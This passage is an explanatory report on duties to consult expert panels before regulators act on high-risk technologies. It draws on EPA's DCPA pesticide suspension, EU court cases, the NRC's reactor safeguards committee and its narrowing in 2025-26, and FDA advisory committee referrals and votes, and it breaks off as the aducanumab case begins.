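# Mandatory and optional expert consultation before regulators decide on high-risk technologies

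## What a duty to consult experts is, and how to tell whether it works

Government agencies decide whether people may sell or use technologies that can do serious harm, such as nuclear reactors, medicines, pesticides and, more recently, AI models. An agency's own staff usually do most of the assessment, but many agencies also consult an expert panel, a group of outside specialists who advise on a decision but do not make it. Consultation is mandatory if the law requires the agency to get the panel's advice before it acts, even if the agency is free to reject that advice, and optional if the agency may choose whether to ask.

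The difference becomes pressing when new evidence suggests that an agency should reconsider a product it has already approved. It can leave the approval alone, narrow it, suspend it or withdraw it. Waiting for better evidence may let a real hazard keep harming people, while acting on a single worrying study may remove a useful product and disrupt the plans of everyone who relied on the approval. The law may also require the agency to hear from someone before it decides, such as the manufacturer, another ministry, a hearing officer or an expert panel.

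The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this choice over DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. In 2013 EPA ordered the manufacturer, AMVAC, to study the chemical's effects on the thyroid, and AMVAC delivered the definitive study in August 2022. According to EPA's *Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products Containing Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate* (2024), thyroid hormones in rat fetuses changed at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, while ten times that dose had no adverse thyroid effect on the mothers. EPA estimated that some workers who handled the product took in as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. After about a year of talks with AMVAC over restrictions, EPA suspended every DCPA product in August 2024 without holding a hearing. It expected a hearing on suspension alone to last about four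 months and one on permanent cancellation at least 18, and it judged the risk too great to let use continue for either period. In a press release, EPA (2024) described the order as its first emergency action of this type in almost 40 years. Later that month, EPA (2024) announced a voluntary cancellation that would make the ban permanent.

### From free choice to binding advice

Rules on consultation differ in how much freedom they leave the agency. Optional consultation leaves the most, since officials decide case by case whether a panel would help. Under a refer-or-explain rule, which US law applies to new drugs, the agency must either send the case to the panel or state in writing why it did not. Under mandatory but non-binding consultation, the agency must consult the panel but may disagree with its advice. Binding advice leaves the least freedom, because the panel takes over part of the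 decision. A binding rule can cover every outcome or only one, for example by allowing the agency to refuse a product that the panel favours but not to approve one that the panel opposes.

Consultation that is optional on paper can be almost mandatory in practice. In the 1990s, European Union law allowed the EU institutions to withdraw their approval of an animal feed additive without an opinion from the scientific committee. The Court of First Instance interpreted that freedom narrowly in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a case about an antibiotic that farmers added to feed. It ruled that when the scientific questions were particularly complex, the institutions could skip the committee only in exceptional circumstances and with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

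Non-binding advice can also be nearly decisive. In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance explained that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not assess a medicine's safety or efficacy itself. The Commission had to consult the EU's expert committee on medicines, then called the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, to get that assessment. It remained free to disagree, but a legal flaw in the committee's opinion would make the Commission's decision unlawful. In this case, the Commission had justified its decisions by citing the committee's conclusions.

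### The parts of a consultation rule

OpenJurist's *Authority of Administrator* reproduces the section of US pesticide law that governs EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel. The section is a useful example because a single paragraph contains almost everything a duty to consult needs.

One part of the duty is the trigger, the condition that sends a case to the panel. EPA must send the panel its proposed and final regulations and any notice that it intends to cancel a pesticide's registration. This trigger depends on the legal form of the decision, so it misses some important decisions, such as EPA's first approval of a pesticide or a voluntary cancellation like the one that ended the DCPA case. Lawmakers can instead tie the trigger to substance, such as a product's novelty or a measured capability above some threshold, but then somebody has to judge whether the product meets the condition.

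The rule also needs a deadline and a provision for what happens if the experts don't respond. Under *Administrative review; suspension*, a neighboring section whose official text is on govinfo, EPA must circulate its draft notice at least 60 days before issuing it. The panel has 30 days to comment, and EPA may proceed if no comment arrives. The EU's procedure for residues of veterinary drugs in food was more flexible. The chairman of a regulatory committee set its deadline according to the urgency of the matter, as recorded in a judgment on BAILII, an archive of case law. The committee's failure to deliver an opinion on one drug led to a dispute over how long the Commission then had to propose its own measures, which the Court of Justice considered in *Pharos SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1999).

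Most duties to consult require the agency to give reasons for a departure, meaning a decision that goes against the panel's advice. EPA has to publish the panel's comments together with its own response, whether or not it agrees. Under the EU medicines rules at issue in *Artegodan*, the Commission had to attach a detailed explanation only when it departed from its committee's advice.

The urgency exception lets the agency act first and consult later, or consult in a shortened form. EPA may skip prior submission to the panel when it finds an imminent hazard to human health, but after an immediate suspension it must "promptly" send the panel the action it has taken. An emergency order also expires unless EPA issues a cancellation notice within 90 days. Under the EU medicines rules, a national government could suspend a product on its own territory while the committee deliberated, provided that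 it gave its reasons to the Commission and the other governments by the next working day. Some emergencies leave time to consult first. The Commission imposed the 1996 ban on exports of British beef during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis as an emergency measure after consulting a scientific veterinary committee, according to a summary of a ruling on the ban in Lexploria, another case-law database.

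### What consistency means

People often hope that mandatory consultation will make decisions more consistent, which can mean at least three things. *Equal treatment* means that similar cases get similar decisions. *Repeatability* means that separate judgments of the same case agree, which researchers can test by giving one file to several panels. *Reasoned change* means that when an agency reverses itself, it does so because of new evidence or for reasons it has stated.

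*Artegodan* shows that a consultation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The case concerned a family of appetite suppressants. In July 1996 the EU's expert committee recommended keeping them on the market with stricter instructions, and the Commission agreed. In August 1999 the committee recommended withdrawing them, and in March 2000 the Commission agreed again. The committee did rather well on equal treatment. It reviewed the substances in parallel because they shared pharmacological characteristics and uses, and it reached the same result for all of them.

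According to the judges, the evidence on the drugs' benefits was identical in 1996 and 1999, and the committee did not think the risks had changed. But the committee had changed its test for benefit. In 1996 it accepted short-term weight loss, while in 1999 it asked for weight loss that lasted at least a year, citing a new consensus among doctors. The Court of First Instance held that a new scientific criterion could not justify withdrawal unless new data or information supported it, and it annulled the decisions for the companies that had sued.

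That is a demanding standard. One can fairly object that scientific standards improve, and that an agency should be able to apply a better test when it comes to see its old one as too lenient. The judges left some room for this in the exceptional case where an authority acknowledges in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong. In *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003), the higher court, the Court of Justice, upheld the annulment solely because the Commission had lacked the power to order the withdrawals. It declined to rule on the other issues, including this standard.

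Consistency is also different from accuracy. An agency that approved every application would be perfectly consistent, but it would approve dangerous products. A panel may therefore make an agency's decisions more consistent without making them more accurate, and it may make them less accurate if it consistently applies a mistaken rule.

An agency's decisions can be inconsistent even if it always agrees with its panel. In *Artegodan*, the Commission followed its committee in both 1996 and 2000, but made opposite decisions on the same evidence of benefit. The rate of agreement is easy to count but hard to interpret, because it may be high for different reasons. The panel may be persuasive, the panel and the agency may read the same file in the same way, or the agency may consult the panel only when it expects support.

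### Why reviewed decisions can look worse

Comparing the decisions a panel reviewed with those it did not will probably be a misleading test of whether the panel helps, because agencies tend to send panels their hard cases. This distortion is called the selection effect, and an invented example shows how large it can be.

Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions, 20 hard and 80 easy. Without a panel, it later reverses 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. If a panel reviews only the hard ones, the reversal rate for those falls to 20%.

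| | 20 hard cases | 80 easy cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals with no panel | 6 (30%) | 4 (5%) | 10 |
| Reversals when a panel reviews the hard cases | 4 (20%) | 4 (5%) | 8 |

The panel has prevented two reversals out of ten. But an observer who sees only the bottom row might conclude that the panel does harm, because the agency reversed 20% of reviewed decisions and 5% of unreviewed ones.

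The same bottom row could come from a panel that really does harm. If the agency would have reversed only 15% of the hard cases on its own, it would have had three reversals among them and seven in total, and the panel would have raised the total to eight. The figures for reviewed and unreviewed decisions would be the same as before. The observer doesn't know the reversal rate for hard cases without a panel, and can't learn it from data on easy cases. Better evidence comes from comparing similar cases before and after a change in the law, or cases that fall just on either side of a trigger. Assigning cases to a panel at random would be better still, though few regulators are likely to allow it.

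Reversals are an imperfect measure. A simple tally would count the DCPA suspension against EPA, even though EPA based it on a study that did not exist when it first approved the product. A fair count has to include the reason for each reversal.

### Arguments for and against a duty

One argument for a duty to consult experts is that it disciplines officials. Officials who know that outside specialists will read a file have to assemble the evidence and ask a clear question, and a mandatory rule makes them do so even when they are busy or feel sure of the answer. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance described thorough and independent scientific advice as a safeguard against arbitrary measures, and considered such safeguards especially important when authorities act on incomplete knowledge.

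Consultation also leaves a public record of reasons. Judges cannot redo the science, but they can check whether a panel has explained how its findings lead to its conclusions, which is roughly the limit the court set in *Artegodan*. Officials who later face a similar case can look up what their predecessors thought, which is probably the most direct way a duty to consult could make decisions more consistent.

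Supporters add that a published opinion helps an agency resist pressure. An agency head who wants to please a minister or a manufacturer has a harder time doing so if the panel has publicly advised the opposite. How well this works depends largely on who picks the panel. The head of EPA appoints the seven members of the pesticide panel from 12 nominees, six named by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. This limits the head's choice, but he or she may ask for another list if the first is unsatisfactory.

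The most obvious drawback is delay. The EU committee opened its review of amfepramone, one of the appetite suppressants, in November 1997 and gave its final opinion in August 1999, after the manufacturers appealed. The Commission did not decide until March 2000. Authorities sometimes act before the experts report. The EU withdrew several feed antibiotics in December 1998, although a scientific working group on antibiotic resistance was not due to report until the middle of 1999, according to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the resulting court cases. But the panel is not always the main source of delay. EPA's panel has 30 days to comment, while a cancellation hearing may take a year and a half.

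Industry may also capture an expert panel, since the people who know most about a technology have often worked for the companies that make it. US pesticide law requires EPA to adopt conflict-of-interest rules for the panel and to publish each nominee's affiliation. Such measures can expose financial ties but do little about a shared professional outlook. In *Artegodan*, the committee supported its claim of a new medical consensus partly with a guideline it had written itself, and the judges found that the guideline did not contain the test in question.

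Critics also argue that a duty dilutes responsibility. The agency can say it followed the experts, while the experts can say they only gave advice. A requirement to explain departures from expert advice may make this worse, because the agency has to defend its decision in writing only when it disagrees with its panel. EPA must respond to its panel in every case, which avoids that bias.

Consultation can also be for show. An agency that has already decided can send experts the file, ask a narrow question and publish a courteous reply. The risk is greatest when experts advise after an emergency measure has taken effect, because the agency would then have to admit a mistake to change it.

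## Nuclear reactors: a mandatory review, narrowed since 2025

US law requires an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), to review every commercial power reactor before the owner may build it and, under the traditional two-step process, again before the owner may run it. The ACRS advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. EPA's pesticide panel, by contrast, has no role when the agency first approves a product. Since May 2025 the president, the NRC and the House of Representatives have all moved to narrow the ACRS's work.

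At the NRC, a staff of engineers and lawyers assesses each application, and a small group of commissioners makes the final decision. The ACRS is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Most of its meetings are open to the public.

### The dispute over the Fermi reactor

In 1956 consultation was still optional. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had set up the committee for its own use and did not have to publish its advice. That year a group of companies asked for a permit to build the Enrico Fermi plant, a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, on Lake Erie near Detroit. Engineers had little experience with this type of reactor. The committee warned that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering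 the public. The Commission issued the construction permit anyway, reasoning that the companies could settle the open questions before the plant started up.

Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into the Atomic Energy Act, requiring it to review power reactor applications and making its reports public. The regulator could still issue a permit despite the experts' doubts, as it had in 1956, but the public would now be able to find out what the experts had said.

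### What the law requires

Two sections of the act govern the committee today. Section 29 creates it, limits it to 15 members and gives it the general task of advising on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. Under Section 182b, the committee "shall review each application" for a construction permit or operating license for a commercial reactor, as quoted in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), which concerns a plant in Wyoming. Amendments to an existing permit or license go to the committee only if the commissioners refer them.

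The review produces a report, which in practice is a letter to the NRC's chairman. The report becomes part of the application's record, and the public can read it unless it contains classified information.

The commissioners need the committee's report before they issue a permit, but they don't have to follow it. Unlike the pesticide law, section 182b does not require them to explain in writing why they depart from it. The pressure on the NRC comes mainly from publicity, since anyone who wants to challenge a permit can cite the committee's doubts.

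### One application: Kemmerer, Wyoming

The reactor developer TerraPower wants to build a plant called Natrium in the town of Kemmerer. The plant would supply 336 megawatts of electricity steadily and up to 500 at peak times, using heat stored in molten salt. Like the Fermi plant, it would have a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The dates below come from the committee's report and from the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025).

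| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 28, 2024 | TerraPower files its application |
| May 21, 2024 | The staff accepts it for detailed review |
| October 8–9 and 21–23, 2025 | An ACRS subcommittee questions TerraPower and the staff |
| November 5–6, 2025 | The full committee completes its review |
| November 16, 2025 | The committee sends its report |
| November 2025 | The staff completes its final safety evaluation |
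| December 18, 2025 | The staff sends its case for the permit to the commissioners |

The committee took 39 days from its first meeting on the application to its report, about 6% of the 630 days between TerraPower's filing and the staff's submission to the commissioners. This figure excludes the committee's work on four letters, written between June 2024 and June 2025, about separate Natrium documents on matters such as fuel testing and emergency planning. It also excludes the hours that the staff and TerraPower spent preparing for the meetings. The staff kept working on its safety evaluation during the 39 days, so not all of that time was delay. The staff finished well ahead of its original schedule and named effective coordination with the ACRS as one of the reasons. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reported that the NRC had issued the permit by May 2026.

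The committee read selected portions of the staff's evaluation rather than going through the whole application. It concentrated on the new ways the plant controls the chain reaction, removes heat and holds in radioactive material, and on whether a new method of building the safety case was good enough.

One issue was a type of accident in which fuel melts and gathers into a shape that speeds up the chain reaction. Designers of earlier sodium reactors planned for such an accident, but TerraPower intends to show that it is too unlikely to be credible and leaves its consequences out of the design and safety analysis. Another issue was containment. Natrium relies on several barriers that together keep radioactive material in, and it allows higher leak rates than earlier sodium reactors did. The committee thought TerraPower could probably justify both choices, given the safety improvements elsewhere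 in the design, but said it would examine them again when the company applies for an operating license. It also described the heat exchanger between the sodium and the salt as one of the least mature parts of the plant.

The committee agreed with the staff, supported the permit and asked for no formal response. This recommendation was fairly easy to make because a construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that. TerraPower had not asked, so the hardest questions could wait for the operating license.

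It is hard to tell what the committee added, because it agreed with the staff, who had already concluded that much of the detail could come later. But a panel can influence a review without disagreeing with the staff. For example, the committee found the application unclear on how TerraPower would treat very rare but severe accidents. Its report records the company's answer, which included a commitment to evaluate any scenario, however unlikely, that would expose a person at the site boundary to more than 1,000 rem over 30 days, a lethal dose. The committee and the staff can hold the company to that commitment when it applies for its operating license.

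### Changing a plant that already has a license

Reactors run for decades, and their owners regularly replace equipment and rewrite procedures. The NRC could not review every change in advance, so its regulations (10 CFR 50.59) let owners make many changes without its approval.

The owner compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, the document that describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. The owner must get a license amendment first if the change affects the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the license, or if it would do any of the following:

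- increase, by more than a minimal amount, how often an accident already analyzed could happen, or how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction;
- increase, by more than a minimal amount, the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those already analyzed;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
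- depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis.

Replacing a worn valve with an equivalent one would normally pass. A digital control system that could make several pumps fail at once might not, even if it were more reliable day to day than the old system, because it could fail in a way nobody had analyzed.

The test depends on how far a change takes the plant from what the NRC has already examined, regardless of what the change costs. The owner applies the test, which saves the NRC a great deal of work but lets an interested party make the first judgment. The owner must therefore send the NRC regular summaries and keep a written evaluation that inspectors can check. If a change fails the test, the NRC staff must do a new review, but the ACRS sees the change only if the commissioners ask. A similar test might help to sort updates to AI models (discussed in a later section).

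### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on May 23, 2025. According to the order, the NRC had been trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of doing so, and only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

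The order directed the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the statute requires. The committee's reviews of permits and licenses were to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." A president cannot repeal section 182b, so the committee still has to review each application, but the order could change how much of each application it examines. The Kemmerer review, which covered selected portions of the application, gives an idea of the result.

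The trigger for review is not entirely clear, because the NRC's own page on the committee paraphrases the order's phrase as "unique, novel and noteworthy." Taken literally, this is much narrower than the order, since an issue would have to meet all three conditions. Safety problems in old plants are often important without being new. For example, in September 2025 the committee reported on a chemical reaction in the concrete of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, according to the NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* (2025). The reaction is noteworthy in a nuclear plant because it can crack concrete, but it is hardly novel, since engineers have known about it for many decades.

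The order also called for the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on whether an existing one may keep running. The time limits would pause only if the applicant was at fault, and a cap on the fees that the NRC can charge would enforce them. Such deadlines change the politics of consultation, because the longer the committee takes, the less time the staff has.

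An expert group convened by the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, supported the aim of modernizing the NRC. But in *Findings of the ANS Executive Order Expert Advisory Group* (2025), the group warned that the deadlines could lead to rushed reviews, or to refusals because time had run out rather than because of a technical fault.

The order did not apply to the Kemmerer application, but the NRC would have missed the 18-month deadline even if the committee had not existed. Counted from TerraPower's filing, the deadline would have fallen on September 28, 2025, ten days before the committee held its first meeting on the application.

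### What changed by the end of 2026

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards first reorganized itself, and by January 2026 it had three subcommittees, for new reactors, safety standards and plant operations, according to its *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026). The plant operations subcommittee considers only matters that the commissioners refer to it. At the time, these were the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and "first-of-a-kind power uprates," which are unusually large or novel increases in the output of existing reactors.

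On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a final rule that wrote the committee's narrower role into its regulations (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). It had planned to publish the rule on April 21, according to a schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The rule also sets a minimum of seven members for the committee, which has had nine over the past year. The law sets a maximum of 15 but no minimum.

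The rule also ends several of the committee's functions:

- The NRC no longer has to send it applications to renew a license, and the provision for referring amendments disappears.
- It stops reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years.
- It loses the right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer from the commissioners within 90 days.
- It no longer looks at matters that the NRC considers tangential to a plant's safety, such as physical security and emergency planning outside the site.

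The commissioners can still ask for a particular review or study. But the changes would probably have excluded some of the committee's recent work, such as its November 2024 letter on TerraPower's method for sizing the Natrium plant's emergency planning zone. Losing the 90-day reply may matter more in the long run, because it was one of the few ways the committee could start a discussion and oblige the commissioners to respond.

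The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, 2026. The NRC used a shortened procedure that it reserves for changes it considers noncontroversial. That description is questionable, because a bill on the same subject caused the sharpest disagreement of the session when a House subcommittee debated six nuclear bills in July, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*. But the advisory committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the rule as "reflective of our mission" in the NRC's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

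It is harder to say whether the committee now does fewer or shorter reviews. The NRC lists five letter reports between the executive order and mid-November 2025, but that number depends on what companies submit. The committee also had to cancel its October meeting because of the government shutdown (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2025). The length of the Kemmerer review is known, but one review isn't enough to show a trend.

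### Who decides what the panel sees

The bill that divided the House subcommittee would go further than the rule, because it would change the statute. As introduced by Representative Diana Harshbarger in July 2026, the House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would have let the ACRS review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests" it. The committee could have proposed a review but would have needed permission to carry it out. Consultation would have become optional again, as it was in 1956, although any report the committee wrote would still have been public.

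Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected to a model in which the committee "only has an ability to say something if the NRC asks them to." Harshbarger promised to work with members who had concerns, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* (2026).

The House passed a version of the bill in November, and it is now before the Senate. A summary in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* describes a milder change, in which the ACRS could decline to review issues that do not merit its attention and would focus on significant and "noteworthy or novel" questions about reactor design that it had not dealt with before.

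If the summary is right, the panel now chooses what to skip, a choice the regulator used to make. The panel could then drop routine work and still pursue something that worries it, and the regulator could no longer keep an awkward case from the experts by controlling the agenda. US oversight of gene therapy trials also came to adopt this form of review by exception. The panel might skip the wrong things, but it would not be doing so to defend a permit, since it does not issue them.

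### Duplication or a second check?

Reformers mainly argue that the conditions that led to the committee's creation no longer hold. According to the Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, the committee was essential in 1957, when nuclear power was largely untested and the regulator had few experts of its own. The NRC has since built up that expertise. They say that giving every application an equivalent review now delays promising new designs while the committee repeats the staff's work on familiar ones.

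The evidence that the committee's review duplicates the staff's is mixed. At Kemmerer both reached the same conclusion, but that could mean that the second review was redundant or that the staff were more careful because they expected it.

The little evidence on delay suggests a modest effect. One example is the 39 days at Kemmerer. Another is the Robinson plant in South Carolina. By May 2026 the NRC had renewed its license in less than 12 months, within the order's deadline, while renewals still had to be referred to the committee. The bottleneck argument is stronger as a forecast, because the committee's list of reactor projects had 14 entries in January 2026, and its nine members could struggle if many of those applications arrived together.

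The savings look small as well. The NRC estimates that the new rule will save $16.1 million in total, presumably over several decades, according to The Vanguard USA, citing the American Nuclear Society. That works out to about $354,000 to $390,000 a year, depending on how the NRC discounts future savings. None of the savings come from the new minimum size, since the committee already has more than seven members.

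Defenders of the committee value it as a second check that may catch what the staff has missed. In an often-cited case from 2020, the committee reviewed a small reactor designed by the company NuScale. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which helps control the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. The committee said that after certain accidents the water could boil and leave its boron behind. The steam would then condense into water with too little boron, which could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed its design, though the committee remained concerned that operators might push such water into the core while recovering from an accident.

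The hazard was serious, and the committee was pressing the point after the staff had spent years on the application. Nobody can know whether the staff would have dealt with the hazard without the committee. The case also partly supports the reformers, because NuScale's design was novel and the narrower trigger would still have required a review. It is a good argument against letting the NRC decide whether to consult, but a weaker one for reviewing every license renewal or every copy of a familiar plant.

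The defenders also have an argument that does not depend on old cases. If the NRC staff's experience makes the committee redundant, the committee becomes less redundant when experienced people leave. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reported that NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks." The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions. The order thus weakens both the staff's ability to find problems and the committee's ability to catch what the staff misses.

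The narrowing may produce better data, because researchers had no unreviewed applications to compare while the committee reviewed everything. Simply comparing novel designs with familiar ones won't help much, because of the selection effect. License renewals are more promising because they are fairly similar to one another, and the committee used to review them but normally won't under the new rule. If renewals after February 2027 take about as long as earlier ones and inspectors later find no more problems than before, the reformers will have a good case that this part of the duty was unnecessary. Serious accidents are far too rare to settle the question, so researchers would have to look at smaller signs, such as defects that inspectors find later or conditions that the NRC has to add after renewal.

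## New drugs in the United States: refer to a panel or explain why not

When a company wants to sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. FDA can consult one of its advisory committees, expert panels made up mainly of doctors and scientists, along with representatives of patients, consumers and industry. FDA chooses which drugs its panels review, whereas every new power reactor has to go before the ACRS. Since 2007, however, FDA has had to give a reason whenever it approves a new type of drug without consulting a panel.

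### What the 2007 rule requires

Congress passed the rule in September 2007, after manufacturers had withdrawn several prominent drugs for safety reasons. It covers drugs that contain no active ingredient FDA has approved before. Under the U.S. Code (2020), before FDA approves such a drug, it must either refer the drug to an advisory committee for review at a meeting or give "a summary of the reasons" for not doing so in the letter that tells the company of its decision.

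The rule applies only to drugs with no previously approved active ingredient, which FDA can check by looking up the ingredients. It leaves out many important decisions, such as whether a company can sell an approved drug for another disease or a product that combines a new ingredient with an old one. It doesn't apply to rejections either, so a company has no right to a panel before FDA turns its drug down. The rule also sets no criteria for choosing between referral and explanation, and FDA does not have to respond to the panel's advice.

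The explanation can be as short as one sentence. In December 2022 FDA approved Krazati, a pill for a type of lung cancer, without consulting a panel. FDA explained in its approval letter that the application "did not raise significant safety or efficacy issues in the intended population."

In the same letter, FDA ordered the manufacturer, Mirati, to run six more trials. One had to confirm that the drug benefits patients. Another had to compare two doses, partly because of a known serious risk of damage to the digestive system. The other four concerned interactions with other drugs.

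These orders don't prove the explanation wrong. FDA had used accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. A panel might have added little, since FDA had approved a similar drug the year before. But the letter doesn't indicate why the open questions about dose and benefit were not "significant," or what would have qualified. It therefore offers little guidance to an official deciding whether to refer the next lung cancer drug.

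### The fall in referrals

FDA has increasingly chosen to explain why it did not refer a drug to a panel. C. Joseph Ross Daval of Harvard Medical School and two colleagues found that only 114 of the 482 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) FDA approved from 2010 to 2021, or 24%, had gone to a panel first (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade*). The share was 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2011, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, and had dropped to 6% by 2021.

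The study counted only approved drugs, so it missed any that a panel reviewed and FDA then refused. A count of meetings shows a smaller but still steep decline. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that panels voted on the first approval of a drug at 26 meetings in 2012 and eight in 2021.

Nobody outside FDA knows exactly why this happened. Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency may have become more selective, that meetings take a lot of time and money to prepare, or that FDA now relies more on its own reviewers. The COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed, but it can't be the main cause. Before the pandemic, FDA had approved more than 100 novel drugs in two years, almost all without a panel, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Breakneck Approval Pace Clashes With Advisory Committee Mandate*,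 which discusses approvals up to 2019.

The reasons FDA has given in its letters for not referring drugs are too broad for the public to judge its choices. The 2022 study therefore asked FDA to publish specific criteria for referral, so that the public could compare each choice with a standard set in advance. Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills went further, accusing FDA of abusing its discretion and calling on Congress to limit that discretion.

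Published criteria would especially help with equal treatment. If the FDA refers one new cancer drug to a panel but not another, outsiders can't currently tell whether it treated similar cases differently or saw a real difference between them.

### How often FDA follows the advice

Two large studies compared panels' votes with what FDA did next. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined all FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 through 2015, including those on medical devices, and found 376 with votes. FDA's final action agreed with the panel's recommendation in 78% of cases. FDA disagreed more often when the panel was divided, and when the question concerned a product's safety rather than a new approval or a new use.

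Daval and colleagues found that FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 panel votes (88%). They studied the 409 meetings that FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021 and took the majority vote as the panel's advice. They excluded meetings without a relevant vote, ties, FDA actions they couldn't classify and votes that a later panel had overridden.

The studies seem to contradict each other about whether FDA was stricter or more lenient than its panel when the two disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that FDA was stricter in 75% of disagreements, while Daval and colleagues found that it was usually more lenient. The table shows Daval and colleagues' results for votes on a drug's first approval, counted at two different times.

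| | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel in favor, and FDA had approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Panel against, and FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

Most of the contradiction disappears when the follow-up time is the same. Zhang and colleagues followed each case for one year. At one year, the first column has 30 disagreements, and FDA was stricter than its panel in 22 of them (73%), almost the same share as in the older study. FDA later approved more drugs, including some that its panels had supported and some that they had opposed. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and in 20 of them FDA had approved a drug that its panel opposed.

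Timing explains little of the gap between 78% and 88%, though, because agreement in the later study had already reached 86% after a year. The rest probably comes from the mix of cases, since the older study covered devices as well as drugs and began two years earlier.

A negative vote often delays approval rather than preventing it. Among drugs that FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, but FDA usually didn't ask the panel to review it. In the eight cases where a panel voted again on the same approval, it voted in favor every time, including six times when it had previously voted against.

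Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, is quoted on this pattern in RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*. She suggested that the FDA seems in effect to be asking its panels, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" If so, a negative vote identifies problems for the company to fix, and a later approval doesn't necessarily mean the FDA disregarded the panel's advice.

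### Why agreement is not consistency

As the *Artegodan* case showed, an agency can follow its panel every time and still decide inconsistently. Neither study can detect this, because both compare the panel's view of a drug with FDA's action on that drug, rather than comparing how FDA treated similar drugs.

FDA's panels could easily give opposite advice on similar drugs, because a panel's membership isn't fixed. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings at which half of the voting members were temporary. The panels and FDA still agreed about 85% of the time. The wording of the questions also varies, and Daval and colleagues note that panels had to answer substantially different questions about essentially the same decision.

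A better test might compare cases like those of three cancer drugs. For each drug, the panel voted to delay a decision until more trial results arrived. FDA waited for the results before it approved pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, but it approved selinexor and olaparib without waiting. The three drugs may have differed in ways that justified the different decisions. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the evidence and FDA's reasoning in all three files, which is much harder than counting votes.

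Studies can differ on whether the same FDA approval went against a panel's advice. Craven lists flibanserin, a treatment for low sexual desire in women, among ten drugs that FDA approved after a negative vote. Daval and colleagues count the approval as an agreement because a second panel voted in favor before FDA approved the drug.

Researchers know even less about whether following a panel leads to better decisions. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of influences on FDA approvals. Its most consistent finding was the close agreement between panels and FDA. But ten of the studies mainly measured how fast FDA approved drugs, not whether it was right to approve them.

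### Aducanumab: a departure with reasons

The best-known recent departure concerned aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two large trials. One seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, and the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 FDA asked a panel whether the favorable trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked.

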